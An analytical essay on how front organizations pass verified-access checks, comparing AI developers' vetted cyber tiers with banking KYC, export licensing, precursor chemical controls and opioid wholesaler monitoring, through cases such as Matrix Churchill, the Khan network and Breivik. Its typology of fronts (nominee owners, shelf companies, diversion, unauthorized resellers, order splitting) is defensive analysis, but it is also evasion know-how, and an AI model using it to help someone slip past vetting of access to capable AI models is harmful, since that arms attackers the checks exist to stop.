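# How front organizations get past verified access, and what has caught them

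## What verified access checks and what a front organization is

A front organization presents a legitimate purpose to obtain something for a hidden user or use. Fronts appear wherever sellers or regulators deal only with customers they have approved. The front gets approved and then serves someone who would have been refused. Customers are approved in this way for weapons-related exports, radioactive sources, bank accounts, precursor chemicals for drugs and explosives, and now the most capable AI models.

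In 2015 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company that supposedly needed a radioactive source to survey boreholes. They leased a unit in a business park and left it empty. A state licensing official visited and took their word that the company would later build secure storage, hire qualified staff and set up safety procedures. At the end of the visit the official handed over a genuine licence, according to GAO's 2016 report *Nuclear Security*. The state revoked it only after GAO disclosed the test in October to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that shares this licensing with the states. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* records no earlier alarm.

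A company can limit part of its service to customers whose identity, and sometimes purpose, it has checked. This is called a verified-access tier. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the AI developer Anthropic runs for computer-security work, has three such tiers. Only organizations can apply for the upper two, so anyone who wants that access needs an organization to apply through.

The question matters now because AI developers have begun to limit their models' strongest hacking abilities to customers who pass such checks. In November, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI would offer the model first to a limited number of customers, with extra identity requirements and monitoring. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security team find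 and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. A front organization that gets in therefore obtains help that the company blocks for the general public.

### Four things a gate can check

Banking has the clearest list of checks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives banks four duties, which its Caribbean counterpart publishes as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. A bank must verify the customer's identity from independent documents. It must identify the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls a company, regardless of who is named on paper. It must understand what the customer wants the account for. And it must keep comparing transactions with what it knows about the customer for as long as the relationship lasts. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*,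 from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, lists the same four duties for American banks.

Without its banking terms, the list applies to any verified access system. It covers whether the entity exists, who owns it, whether it has a plausible need, and what it does after acceptance. The identity and ownership checks come before acceptance and together are called know-your-customer (KYC).

It is easy to check that an organization exists, but a front organization can easily pass that check. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) described an earlier GAO test for which investigators had incorporated two bogus businesses. NRC guidance at the time suggested that a licence examiner ask the state whether it had registered the applicant, and the state would have truthfully confirmed that it had.

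Ownership is harder to check because the bank starts with what the customer declares. FinCEN requires a bank to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company, plus an individual who controls it. The weak point is the nominee, a person who lends their name to a company that somebody else runs. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by FATF and the Egmont Group, the international network of financial intelligence units, found nominees in a large majority of its 106 cases. Appointing a nominee is lawful in most countries, so a company's papers can be valid and still identify the wrong person.

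Checking for a plausible need takes judgement and probing questions. GAO's investigators sent two more invented companies to other regulators in 2015, and both failed this check. One regulator pressed them about their past business and could not confirm the work history they had invented for the company's radiation safety officer. The other wanted to see the storage container in place before it would issue a license. Need is even harder to judge in computer security, because the same test of a computer system is legitimate with its owner's permission and a crime without it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes broader access depend on confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether anyone authorized the work. Only the first is a fact about the customer, since the targets and the authorization can change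 with every job.

The last check is on conduct after acceptance, which is the only check with no end date and can reopen the others. Under the FATF text, a bank may rely on its earlier identification of a customer until it has reason for doubt, such as when the customer starts operating the account in a materially different way that does not fit the customer's business. This check matters more as gatekeepers repeat the early ones less often. For instance, a 2026 FinCEN ruling relieves banks of the duty to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners again each time the company opens an account.

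### Five kinds of front

Anti-money-laundering officials use "front company" in a narrower sense than the definition above. FATF and the Egmont Group use it to mean a fully functioning business that disguises illicit finance, whereas a shell company has no operations, staff or significant assets. Either can be a front organization in the broad sense, and so can some customers that are neither.

A paper company is a shell company used as a front. It has a registration and perhaps a website, but no real operations. Some are shelf companies, which their founders register and leave dormant, so they have existed for a while without doing any business. Shell companies can also have lawful uses, so a gatekeeper cannot refuse them all.

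A staffed company with a cover business costs far more to run than an empty unit. It has premises, employees and real customers, and it uses some of what it buys, so a site visit that would expose an empty unit finds a working firm. But the company cannot honestly explain why it orders more than the cover business uses.

A front organization can also be a genuine company that has changed hands, openly or secretly. Its references and certificates are authentic, but the people who earned them may have left. If the takeover happens after the ownership check, every statement in the file was true when the company made it.

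A genuine customer that diverts part of what it gets may not have lied when it applied. Diversion means passing legally obtained goods or access to an unauthorized user. When its order is checked, a laboratory that needs ten units but orders twelve and passes two on looks exactly like one that needs twelve. A customer can also keep everything in-house and still have a hidden use. With an AI model, that use might be distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

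A reseller is an intermediary that buys access and passes it on, with or without the provider's consent. An unauthorized reseller differs from a diverting customer in that its business is passing access on, and it may serve many customers without knowing who they are. Anthropic, for example, requires an approved security firm to get a separate approval before it does work for clients. In the managed service that Anthropic permits, the client receives finished results and never prompts the model. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without that approval.

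The table sets out which checks each kind can pass without telling a lie.

| Kind of front | Entity exists | Declared owner is the real one | Plausible need | Conduct fits the declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper company | Yes | Seldom | No | No |
| Staffed company with a cover business | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, up to what the cover business uses | In part |
| Genuine company, bought or captured | Yes | Yes, if the takeover comes after the check | Yes, on its past record | Until the new controllers' wishes show |
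| Genuine customer that diverts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the share it keeps |
| Unauthorized reseller | Yes | Often | Only for its own use | No |

Every front in the table has a "yes" in the existence column, so a registry lookup cannot separate them from honest applicants. A lookup should at least stop an entirely invented organization, which need not be a company, but even that is not certain. Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) describes how GAO investigators applied to a Defense Department programme as a fictitious law-enforcement agency. They cited an invented statute as its legal basis, and officials approved the agency.

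The cases further down the table involve fewer lies. A strict document check works best against the paper company and hardly at all against the diverting customer, whose documents are honest. Catching that customer depends almost entirely on what the provider can see after granting access.

### Signals that appear after acceptance

A post-verification signal is any evidence about a customer that appears after the gatekeeper has accepted them. These signals fall into five groups, and which ones a gatekeeper can get varies a good deal from trade to trade.

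Usage monitoring means watching what an accepted customer does with the access, using rules, statistics or human review. It suits services because the provider can observe their use. A bank sees every transaction on its own accounts, and Anthropic requires data retention in its security programme so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. A firm that sells a drum of chemicals can't see how the buyer uses it after delivery.

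Payments and network links can reveal a front whose behaviour looks normal. FATF treats money from unknown or unconnected third parties as a sign of higher risk, and FATF and the Egmont Group list as a warning sign a person who has signing authority over a company's accounts for no clear reason. A network link is something that supposedly separate customers share, such as an address, a director or a device. These links are especially useful because one exposed front can lead to another.

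Inspections and audits are the classic signal for physical goods. They include the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared. Inspections and audits take staff time, usually cover only a sample, and can come too late for goods that a buyer can move or consume quickly.

Reports by other sellers matter because a front can split its orders among suppliers. In the 2015 test, the investigators obtained a commitment from one supplier, altered the paper licence and obtained a second commitment from another. Each supplier saw one ordinary order, but the two radioactive sources together came to a quantity in a more dangerous category than the licence allowed. In the GAO interview *Licensing Dangerous Radioactive Materials* (2016), GAO's David Trimble said the suppliers had done nothing wrong, since no rule required them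 to verify the licence. In banking, suspicious activity reports are meant to close this sort of gap. A bank or seller must file one with the authorities when a customer's conduct looks illicit, which lets the authorities combine reports from firms that never speak to each other.

Tips and intelligence come from sources outside the commercial relationship, such as a former employee, a rival or a foreign government. The gatekeeper has little control over whether or when they arrive.

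Following up a signal can alert the customer, because sudden questions show that somebody is suspicious. Under the FATF text, a bank that reasonably believes its questions would tip the customer off may skip them and file the report instead.

### What the record leaves out

Most of what we know about front organizations comes from ones that were exposed, because a front that nobody exposes leaves no court file. A collection of cases therefore leaves out the successful fronts. This is the reverse of the usual survivorship bias, which leaves out the failures.

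The FATF and Egmont study shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from collected cases. Among its 106 cases, shell companies were a key feature and fully functioning front companies were less common. People who hide assets may prefer shells because they are cheap, or working businesses may hide assets better and so appear in fewer case collections. The cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Only four of the professional intermediaries in them had noticed and reported anything suspicious. That is a poor record, but a scheme that an alert lawyer stopped on the first day might never have become a case.

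A little arithmetic shows how much is missing. The base rate is the share of all customers who are in fact fronts. The number of known fronts is the number of customers, times the base rate, times the share of fronts that somebody exposes:

known fronts = customers × base rate × share exposed

Suppose a seller has 20,000 customers, ten of them known fronts. Those ten could be all the fronts among its customers, a base rate of one in 2,000, or they could equally be 1% of the fronts, a base rate of one in 20. Case files give only the number of known fronts, so they can't be used to determine either the base rate or the share detected.

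They also record some signals more often than others. A prosecution leaves a public record, but a seller that quietly closes an account may leave none, and an intelligence service may prefer to keep its role out of the record. A count of what exposed the known fronts therefore partly reflects which methods get recorded.

In a covert test, investigators or researchers try to pass a gate under a false identity to measure how often it fails. This avoids part of the problem, because the testers know how many fronts they sent and can report a failure rate. In GAO's 2015 test, investigators obtained one licence in three attempts. That is very little data, and a standard 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 percent to about 91 percent. The investigators also meant their companies to fail the site visit and did nothing to furnish the units, so the result applies to flimsy fronts,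 and a well-funded one should do better.

Accounts also differ on what failed. White (2016), writing for the NRC, attributed the licence to staff who had not completed all the required steps, and noted that the two offices that refused had completed them. That would mean the procedure itself was sound. GAO put more weight on an official who accepted promises without enough scrutiny. The distinction makes no practical difference to a front, but a regulator would fix the first problem with training and the second perhaps with a stricter rule.

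A covert test also measures only the check it targets. In a later round, begun in 2020, GAO used five shell companies and counterfeit licences to test sellers and import controls, and by NRC's account it ordered radioactive sources from two domestic vendors. That result does not measure how often a regulator would have licensed the same companies. Testers also usually stop before doing anything a monitor could notice. The 2015 licence went unchallenged from August to October, but the investigators never took delivery of a source, so there was nothing on the premises for an inspector to find.

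## Weapons procurement networks and export licences, 1980s to 2004

An export licence is harder to police than the licences GAO's invented companies applied for, because the seller applies for it and the customer is in another country. GAO's companies applied in their own names, and an official could visit them.

An exporter first checks whether its product is on its government's control list. If it is, the exporter applies to the licensing office and encloses an end-user statement, which declares who will use the goods and for what. Officials check the buyer against a list of denied parties, whom exporters are not allowed to supply, and may also consult the foreign and defence ministries. Many listed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A lathe that turns engine parts can also turn shell casings, so the decision often depends on the end-user statement, which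 comes from the buyer through an exporter who wants the sale.

At the start of the 1980s, no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology, according to *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. Exporting states began to coordinate controls on chemicals in 1985 and on missile technology in 1987.

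In November 1989 an opposition MP asked whether Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry, was supplying Iraq's missile programme. The trade minister John Redwood replied that officials examined all licence applications carefully and that he had no reason to believe the company had broken the rules (Hansard 1989). That same month the company received licences for machines that it had declared were for civilian use but that would make bomb and rocket fuses.

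In 1988, about 85 people in West Germany's export office handled 100,000 applications, or roughly five per person every working day. Careful examination was hardly possible at that rate, and officials often accepted the declared end use at face value. The figures come from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws*, part of the Institute for Science and International Security's 2003 collection *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

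### Iraq's purchasing companies in Europe

Iraq's buyers set up some companies and bought others. Anees Wadi, an Iraqi expatriate, founded front companies across Europe that could be listed as the end-user on licence applications. Matrix Churchill was a genuine manufacturer in financial trouble when TMG Engineering bought it in October 1987. Iraq controlled TMG through a second company, but the management presented TMG as a group of European and Middle Eastern investors. Safa al Habobi, who ran Iraq's procurement, chaired all three companies. By 1989 Matrix Churchill's annual turnover was about £40 million, more than £10 million of it from Iraq, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Matrix Churchill Group*.

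Most of the paperwork was in order. The company was old and well known, the machines were real, and the government had issued licences, but the stated purpose was false. For one contract, to equip a plant for artillery rockets, the company wrote that the machines were for mechanical engineering and the production of metal components, a description vague enough to cover rocket parts.

Iraq also took a half share in H+H Metalform, a small German firm whose machines formed thin, precise tubes. Such tubes suit missile bodies and the rotors of gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. According to the owner's defence lawyer, Rietz, in *German Companies, Deliveries to Areas of Tension*, banks refused to finance an Iraqi order for nine machines, so the Iraqis advanced the money and took the stake as security. The parties then invented a civilian use, milk and oil separators. *False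 End-User Statements*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, adds that this claim appeared in every later application and that Iraq supplied supporting information.

Two Matrix Churchill managers, Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson, were passing information to British intelligence. A secret report, marked for distribution to the trade department on 30 November 1987, named two Iraqi munitions factories that would use the imported machinery. One factory was to make 150,000 shells of a single calibre each year. The department approved Matrix Churchill's licences on 2 December. The head of licensing later testified that such reports went to a central document section, which he visited every two or three weeks, and that he had not seen this one in time. Foster (1993) reported this testimony in *Iraq inquiry to question role of security service*.

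In December 1988 a briefing told the defence minister Lord Trefgarne that, according to intelligence sources, Matrix Churchill's lathes would make shells and missiles. The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers* includes the briefing in its extracts from the official inquiry by the judge Sir Richard Scott. The newspaper also reported that an official wrote that month that the prime minister had agreed to leave the licences in force to protect an intelligence source. The delay in the document section therefore can't explain why the licences stayed in force. Other ministers knew less, and Scott found that William Waldegrave, at the Foreign Office, would have held out against the company's applications had he known the true state of the intelligence. HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996), a press release defending the minister,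 quotes that finding.

Sellers also reported suspicious orders. In June 1988 the forging company Walter Somers and its local MP told the trade and defence ministries that they were worried about an order for large steel tubes. The trade department kept no written record of the warning and decided that the tubes needed no licence. Its licensing staff therefore could not connect the order with a similar one at Sheffield Forgemasters, according to the Scott extracts in The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996). The tubes were sections of an enormous gun for Iraq. The authorities seized gun parts in April 1990, almost two years after the warning.

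A warning in California that summer led instead to a sting operation. Jerold Kowalsky, whose company had sold electrical capacitors to Iraq for years, received an order with specifications that he thought fitted only a nuclear detonator. He called US Customs and the CIA, and an undercover Customs agent joined him in 18 months of negotiations with the Iraqis and their London intermediary, Euromac. The Los Angeles Times' *Fishy Order From Iraq Put Sting in Operation* (1990) bases its account on an indictment and an interview with Kowalsky. The purpose of the parts remained in dispute. According to The Independent, the court hearing the appeal of two Euromac executives was told that UN inspections had found no sign of these devices in Iraq's nuclear programme.

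Matrix Churchill's exposure began in March and May 1990, when the West German authorities told British Customs that Iraq was diverting the company's machines to military use. Investigators visited in June and found signs of export offences in the company's records. Customs had already seen an intelligence report from October 1989 on the same exports, but had failed to appreciate its significance and had destroyed its copy in May 1990 as a matter of routine. These details come from the prosecutors' own account, HM Customs and Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996). The trial collapsed in November 1992, after the former trade minister Alan Clark accepted that machine-tool makers might have understood from him that they need not state their machines' true use.

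The trade continued despite the investigation until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and the UN imposed an embargo, nearly three years after the purchase of Matrix Churchill. After the war, UN inspectors could enter the factories, and by the end of 1992 they had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools, 50 of them in the missile programme, and were looking for another 100. Even so, they did not grasp the full importance of Iraq's main centrifuge research site until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the head of the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq disclosed much more, according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, in Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks.

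### The Khan network and the BBC China

Abdul Qadeer Khan built up Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme with equipment from abroad. By his own account in *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, overseas companies bought the equipment and passed it on for a commission of 15 to 25 percent. Khan later used such middlemen to sell the technology to other countries. According to *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Libya approached him in 1997 and ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which would need about a million parts.

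Some of those parts came from a factory near Kuala Lumpur called SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff. The fullest account is a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). In 2001 Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, brought SCOPE what looked like a contract for oil and gas components. He placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, machined it into 14 types of component, and sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

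No one applied for an export licence in Malaysia. The aluminium was not a controlled material, and Malaysian nuclear law did not cover the finished parts. The shipping papers correctly named a buyer in Dubai. When police showed Malaysian nuclear experts photographs of the parts, the experts said the parts could have come from many kinds of machine, so an inspector at the factory gate would probably have let them through.

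Tinner took back each technical drawing when a component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. The staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. The parent company's spokeswoman told the Taipei Times (2004) that SCOPE made no background checks on clients and had never asked what the parts were for. That is hard to reconcile with the police account, in which the staff thought they were making oil and gas equipment. The police had reasons to be gentle. The prime minister's son controlled the parent company, as The Washington Times (2004) reported, and the police used much of their press release to argue that Malaysia broke no rules.

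The CIA had penetrated SCOPE, so it did not have to rely on the factory's staff becoming suspicious. Satellites followed the last shipment to Dubai. There someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to Sanger and Bonner, who covered the case for The New York Times. On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the ship in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers.

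The police inventory lists only centrifuge parts, none of them rotating ones, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* put the cargo at 1,000 centrifuges. The listed items total about 25,000 pieces, or 2.5 percent of what the Libyan plant needed. Tahir told police that a Turkish supplier's consignment on the same ship went on to Libya untouched, and that he sent another one through Dubai two weeks later. If so, the search caught only what the agencies already knew about.

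The seizure helped push Libya to renounce its weapons programmes that December, and Libya then handed over centrifuge designs and plans for a bomb. The seizure also led South African police to a workshop near Johannesburg, where a raid in September 2004 uncovered equipment for running 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. By then Khan's associates had been selling centrifuge technology for at least nine years, counting from the first shipment to Iran that Tahir admitted arranging, in 1994 or 1995.

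### Did licensing help to catch them?

A West German tip set off the Matrix Churchill investigation, and the CIA found a cargo that no licensing office had considered. These cases suggest that intelligence, rather than licensing, catches fronts, but they do not prove it.

Intelligence agencies sometimes knew about a front for years without stopping it. British intelligence knew where Iraq's machines were going almost three years before the exports ended. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated Khan's network by 2000, but the deliveries to Libya continued until 2003. An agency with a source inside a front has a reason to let it keep operating. Britain approved many of Matrix Churchill's licences partly to protect its sources and to learn more about Iraq's arms industry.

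Intelligence agencies also missed an entire nuclear programme. In 1981 Iraq chose electromagnetic separation, an old way of enriching uranium, partly because the main equipment was not on any nuclear control list. It bought presses, furnaces and machine tools abroad without alerting the suppliers or Western intelligence. The programme's full extent became known only when inspectors arrived in 1991.

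The argument for licensing is that it forced buyers to use indirect routes that left evidence, and UNMOVIC's history supports this quite well. After the controls of the mid-1980s, Iraq ran short of chemicals for its weapons, failed to buy large fermenters for its biological programme, and fell behind on missiles. It still obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of chemicals, but it paid more and used longer chains of brokers, bank accounts and shipping agents. Each extra link produced records outside Iraq's control. Inspectors later traced one supplier from the packaging of bacterial growth media they found in Iraq. The supplier's sales figures helped them press Iraq into admitting in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme.

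Khan may have used a factory in Malaysia to get around export controls, though this is a guess about motive. The police account does not give export controls as the reason for choosing Malaysia. The new workshop needed imported machines, a resident consultant and months of production, all of which gave the CIA more to find.

These two cases give little support to the stronger claim that refusals gave investigators a trail. In 1985 the German office refused H+H a licence to sell a machine to a Soviet customer. The firm reapplied to sell the same customer an equally capable machine with a lower power rating on paper, and the office approved it. In February 1990 the US State Department warned nine governments that an Iraqi arms establishment called Nassr was seeking glass-fibre technology for missiles. Matrix Churchill's American sister company was then arranging a glass-fibre plant that Nassr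 had originally ordered, but the customer's name had since changed to TECHCORP. US licensing officials leaned towards refusing a licence, but after heavy lobbying they decided the technology didn't need one. They apparently did not know that TECHCORP belonged to Iraq's military industry.

Licensing gave honest sellers a reason to speak up. Kowalsky called Customs because he knew the export would be illegal. Licensing also gave investigators a written statement of purpose to compare with a company's files, which was how Customs built its case against Matrix Churchill. It was a poor filter, but it produced useful tips and evidence, provided that somebody wrote them down and passed them on. For unlisted goods it produced neither, leaving only intelligence or an inspection.

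### What governments changed

Germany first gave its export officials more time for each application. Within a few years the export office had four times the staff and a quarter of the applications, or about 75 per person each year instead of nearly 1,200. German courts also became stricter. In 1998 a judge treated unfinished centrifuge parts as finished ones because they had no other use.

Catch-all controls address the gap in the lists by requiring a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are for a weapons programme, or if the government has told it so. The United States also names risky end-users on its public Entity List, and exporters must apply for a licence before sending them any item that the rules cover. By 2003 the list included more than 90 companies in Pakistan alone. Once a buyer is listed, exporters can no longer claim that they didn't know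 of the risk, unless the buyer starts using another name.

Governments also began to share their refusals. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting states, adopted rules for dual-use goods under which a member that refuses a licence notifies the others. They agree not to approve an essentially identical sale without consulting that member first. This makes it harder for a front to take a rejected order to another country, and it gives the other members the kind of lead that was missing in the 1980s. The rules don't help when nobody applies for a licence or when the seller's country is outside the group, as Malaysia was. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt export controls, and Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010.

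Catch-all rules still depend on what the seller knows. A firm that never asks about the end use may have nothing to suspect, and SCOPE said it had not asked. In the 2006–07 session, a UK parliamentary committee considered remedying this with a legal duty on exporters to ask about the intended use of their goods. It concluded that such a duty was "not yet justified".

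## Chemicals and medicines sold only to registered buyers, 1988 to today

By the time the British committee decided against making exporters ask what their goods were for, sellers of drug ingredients had been under a stricter duty for almost twenty years. In December 1988 governments adopted the United Nations' *Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*. It covers drugs and their precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make them. Most precursors have large legal markets, so governments could not just ban them.

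Under the convention, governments may license everyone who makes or distributes the listed chemicals and stop them from stockpiling more than their business normally needs. Shipping papers must name the exporter, the importer and, where possible, the final recipient, and firms must keep those papers for at least two years. For chemicals on the stricter of the two lists, an importing country can ask for notice before each export, which gives its officials time to find out whether the buyer exists and has a use for the goods. Manufacturers, importers, wholesalers and retailers must also report suspicious orders to the authorities, according to the extract in *International regulations*, from Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria.

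That last duty puts sellers in much the same position as banks, which have to file suspicious activity reports. It can fail because nobody who could judge a warning sign recognizes it, or because somebody does recognize it, or has been told plainly enough, and then does nothing useful about it. Better data can help with the first problem but does little for the second, which requires a particular person with the time, the authority and a reason to act.

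### Orders that looked ordinary

The convention's lists did not cover the ingredients of nerve agents. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) point out in *Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect's weapons development and earlier attacks are less well known than the subway attack. Aum bought chemicals through companies that its members ran. Suppliers saw a registered business ordering industrial chemicals, and Japanese law did not yet ban making sarin, so sellers had no reason to call the police unless an order looked very odd.

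Suppliers missed the warning signs in Aum's purchases, and the sales records became useful only after people had died. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight. Police traced the chemicals to companies connected with the sect, and that autumn they found traces of sarin production in soil near its compound. They understood what the purchases meant, but they were wary of moving against a legally recognized religious organization and acted too slowly. They planned their big raid for 22 March 1995, and Aum attacked the subway on 20 March.

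Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, decongestants that are also raw materials for methamphetamine, tested the registration model more directly. The United States passed precursor controls in 1988 but exempted finished medicines, so traffickers turned to tablets. In 1993 Congress made distributors of ephedrine tablets register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and in 1996 it tightened the rules on pseudoephedrine too. Some registered firms went on to supply the illegal trade.

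Their registrations were genuine, so DEA investigators had to audit wholesalers' stock and compare their sales with what a small shop could plausibly sell to people with colds. Some convenience stores were buying far more than that, and some wholesalers could not account for everything they had received. A single order would not have revealed this to someone who did not know what a convenience store normally sells.

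In 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia later found that the drug's price tripled but returned to its old level within four months. In 2005 Congress extended the checks to retail customers, who must show identification and sign a log when they buy medicines containing these precursors.

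### A payment of 121 kroner

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, first with a bomb in Oslo's government quarter and then with guns on the island of Utøya. He had built the bomb on a rented farm, using fertilizer he bought through a company called Breivik Geofarm. The 22 July Commission (22. juli-kommisjonen, 2012), which Norway's government appointed to examine the attacks, traced how the company came to look like a farm.

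Breivik had founded the company in 2009. In March 2011 he changed its registered trade to growing vegetables, and in April he signed a lease on a farm and registered its address. The landlord checked the company and Breivik's tax records beforehand and found nothing wrong, although he wondered why his tenant cared so much about keeping fertilizer dry. By the end of April the company had customer accounts with a farm supplier, and it bought the fertilizer on 4 May. A supplier who checked the register would have found a vegetable business at a farm address.

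Breivik's name had reached the security service five months earlier. Norwegian customs had joined Global Shield, a project in which more than 70 countries watched trade in chemicals that can be used to make explosives. An adviser at the customs directorate noticed that a Norwegian had imported one of these chemicals from a seller in Poland. On his own initiative, he searched Norway's register of foreign payments for other people who had paid the same seller and found 63 payments by 41 people. Breivik's payment of 121 kroner, roughly $20, was the smallest.

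On 3 December 2010 the adviser sent the list to PST, Norway's police security service. Three days later he forwarded an opinion from the civil protection directorate, in which an official wrote that the chemicals in the first import could be used to make explosives and that the police should know. The postal service had also told him it was worried about a growing number of small parcels from Poland.

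A liaison officer at PST searched the service's files for the importer but not for the 41 payers. He passed the papers to the weapons proliferation section, which replied that it dealt only with exports. For months managers discussed whether a case about legal chemicals deserved priority and who should have it. One officer, whose work included weapons intelligence, had wanted it since February, but he needed approval from his superior, who was waiting for a decision from above. When he got the case on 28 April, he replied that he would be on leave for the next ten weeks and would work on it over the summer, but he had not yet dealt with the papers when the bomb went off.

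The first public accounts were muddled. SBS's *Police probed Breivik in March* (2011) reported that PST's head, Janne Kristiansen, said three days after the attacks that the service had received a list of 50 to 60 names in March. That November a newspaper obtained a confidential customs report on Global Shield. According to News in English's *‘Attacks could have been prevented’* (2011), the report suggested that better coordination between police and customs could have stopped Breivik. The finance minister replied, in an answer published by Stortinget, Norway's parliament, that the report contained no such statement.

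Two later reviews disagreed about what a prompt search would have found. PST's own review, *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), checked the 41 names against police registers. Of the 41, 22 appeared in the registers, 13 had gun permits and three had some recorded connection with explosives. Fewer than ten stood out, and Breivik was not among them. He had an old fine for graffiti, a conviction for riding a moped while drunk, and permits for two rifles. If officers had visited him that winter, they would have found him living with his mother in Oslo. PST could also keep unverified information for only four months, so an entry made in December would have lapsed in early April, just as he was signing the lease.

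The 22 July Commission thought this reasoning took PST's usual way of working too much for granted. Global Shield had supplied a list of risk indicators, and Breivik matched several. His company was new, his goods went to a private address, and he was importing for a farm business while living in a city flat. Customs, postal and gun records together would have shown much more, including purchases of body armour and weapon parts. The commission called the handling of the tip blameworthy, but it could not conclude that PST could or should have found him.

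PST clearly ignored a tip about 41 people, but it is much less clear that the tip pointed to Breivik. The list was still worth following up. After the attacks, PST contacted 139 people who had dealt with sellers like the Polish one, and two raised particular suspicion over explosives. Both had been on the December list, and police arrested one of them.

The fertilizer order was probably a better chance. PST was already visiting exporters to ask them to watch for suspicious customers, and it conceded in its review that it could have asked fertilizer sellers to do the same. If it had, the order in May might well have led to a report and a visit to the farm while Breivik was making the bomb there. PST added that this would have required money and priorities it did not have, and that sellers might have sent in many useless tips.

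It also describes a reason for officers to be timid. PST's overseers looked for files that the service should not have opened, but nobody checked whether it was registering too little or failing to follow up on worrying information. Some officers believed the threshold for opening a file was higher than it was.

### Opioid wholesalers and their own alarms

American drug wholesalers knew far more about their customers than fertilizer dealers do about theirs. Every pharmacy that bought opioids needed a state licence and a DEA registration, and wholesalers could compare each order with the pharmacy's earlier ones. This makes opioid wholesaling the fullest test of usage monitoring of verified buyers.

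*Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Judge Pillard, 2017), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out the rules. A wholesaler must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, including those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart substantially from a normal pattern, and must report them to the DEA. It can then refuse to ship, or it can investigate and ship only if it determines that diversion is unlikely.

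Masters Pharmaceutical sold medicines to pharmacies across the country. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled in 2009, paid $500,000 and built a monitoring system. For each drug, the computer worked out a limit for every customer:

limit = the customer's highest monthly total in the previous six calendar months

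If a customer's orders over any 30 days exceeded the limit, the computer held the latest one. For example, if the most a pharmacy had ordered in any month of the past half-year was 6,000 tablets, an order that raised its 30-day total to 6,500 would be held until a staff member reviewed it. The computer also held orders that came more often than before or at unusual times.

A limit based only on a pharmacy's own past orders would miss one that had sold to the black market all along, because its limit would already be high and its orders steady. To catch that pharmacy, somebody had to look at the rest of its business. At one of Masters' customers, controlled drugs made up 60 to 80 percent of medication sales. Another took cash for 85 percent of its controlled-drug prescriptions. A third was paying $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, so it was hard to see how the pharmacy made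 a profit legally.

Masters' main problem, however, was that staff mishandled hundreds of orders after the computer had held them. They were supposed to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation independently and get a list of everything it had dispensed in the most recent month. Often they did none of this. They deleted some held orders, shipped others after reducing them until they looked normal, and released others unchanged.

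When staff did call, they tended to believe what they heard. One pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, and there is no record that anyone asked for the homes' names. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked what kind of medicine they practised. Employees justified some orders as within the limit, although the computer had held them for exceeding it. They also repeatedly noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", but did not tell the DEA about their reservations.

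Trimming an order may have kept some oxycodone off the street, as Pillard acknowledges, but it also hid the pharmacy's original request from the DEA. The DEA needed that information to spot customers who split their orders among wholesalers. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA have similar difficulty spotting split orders.

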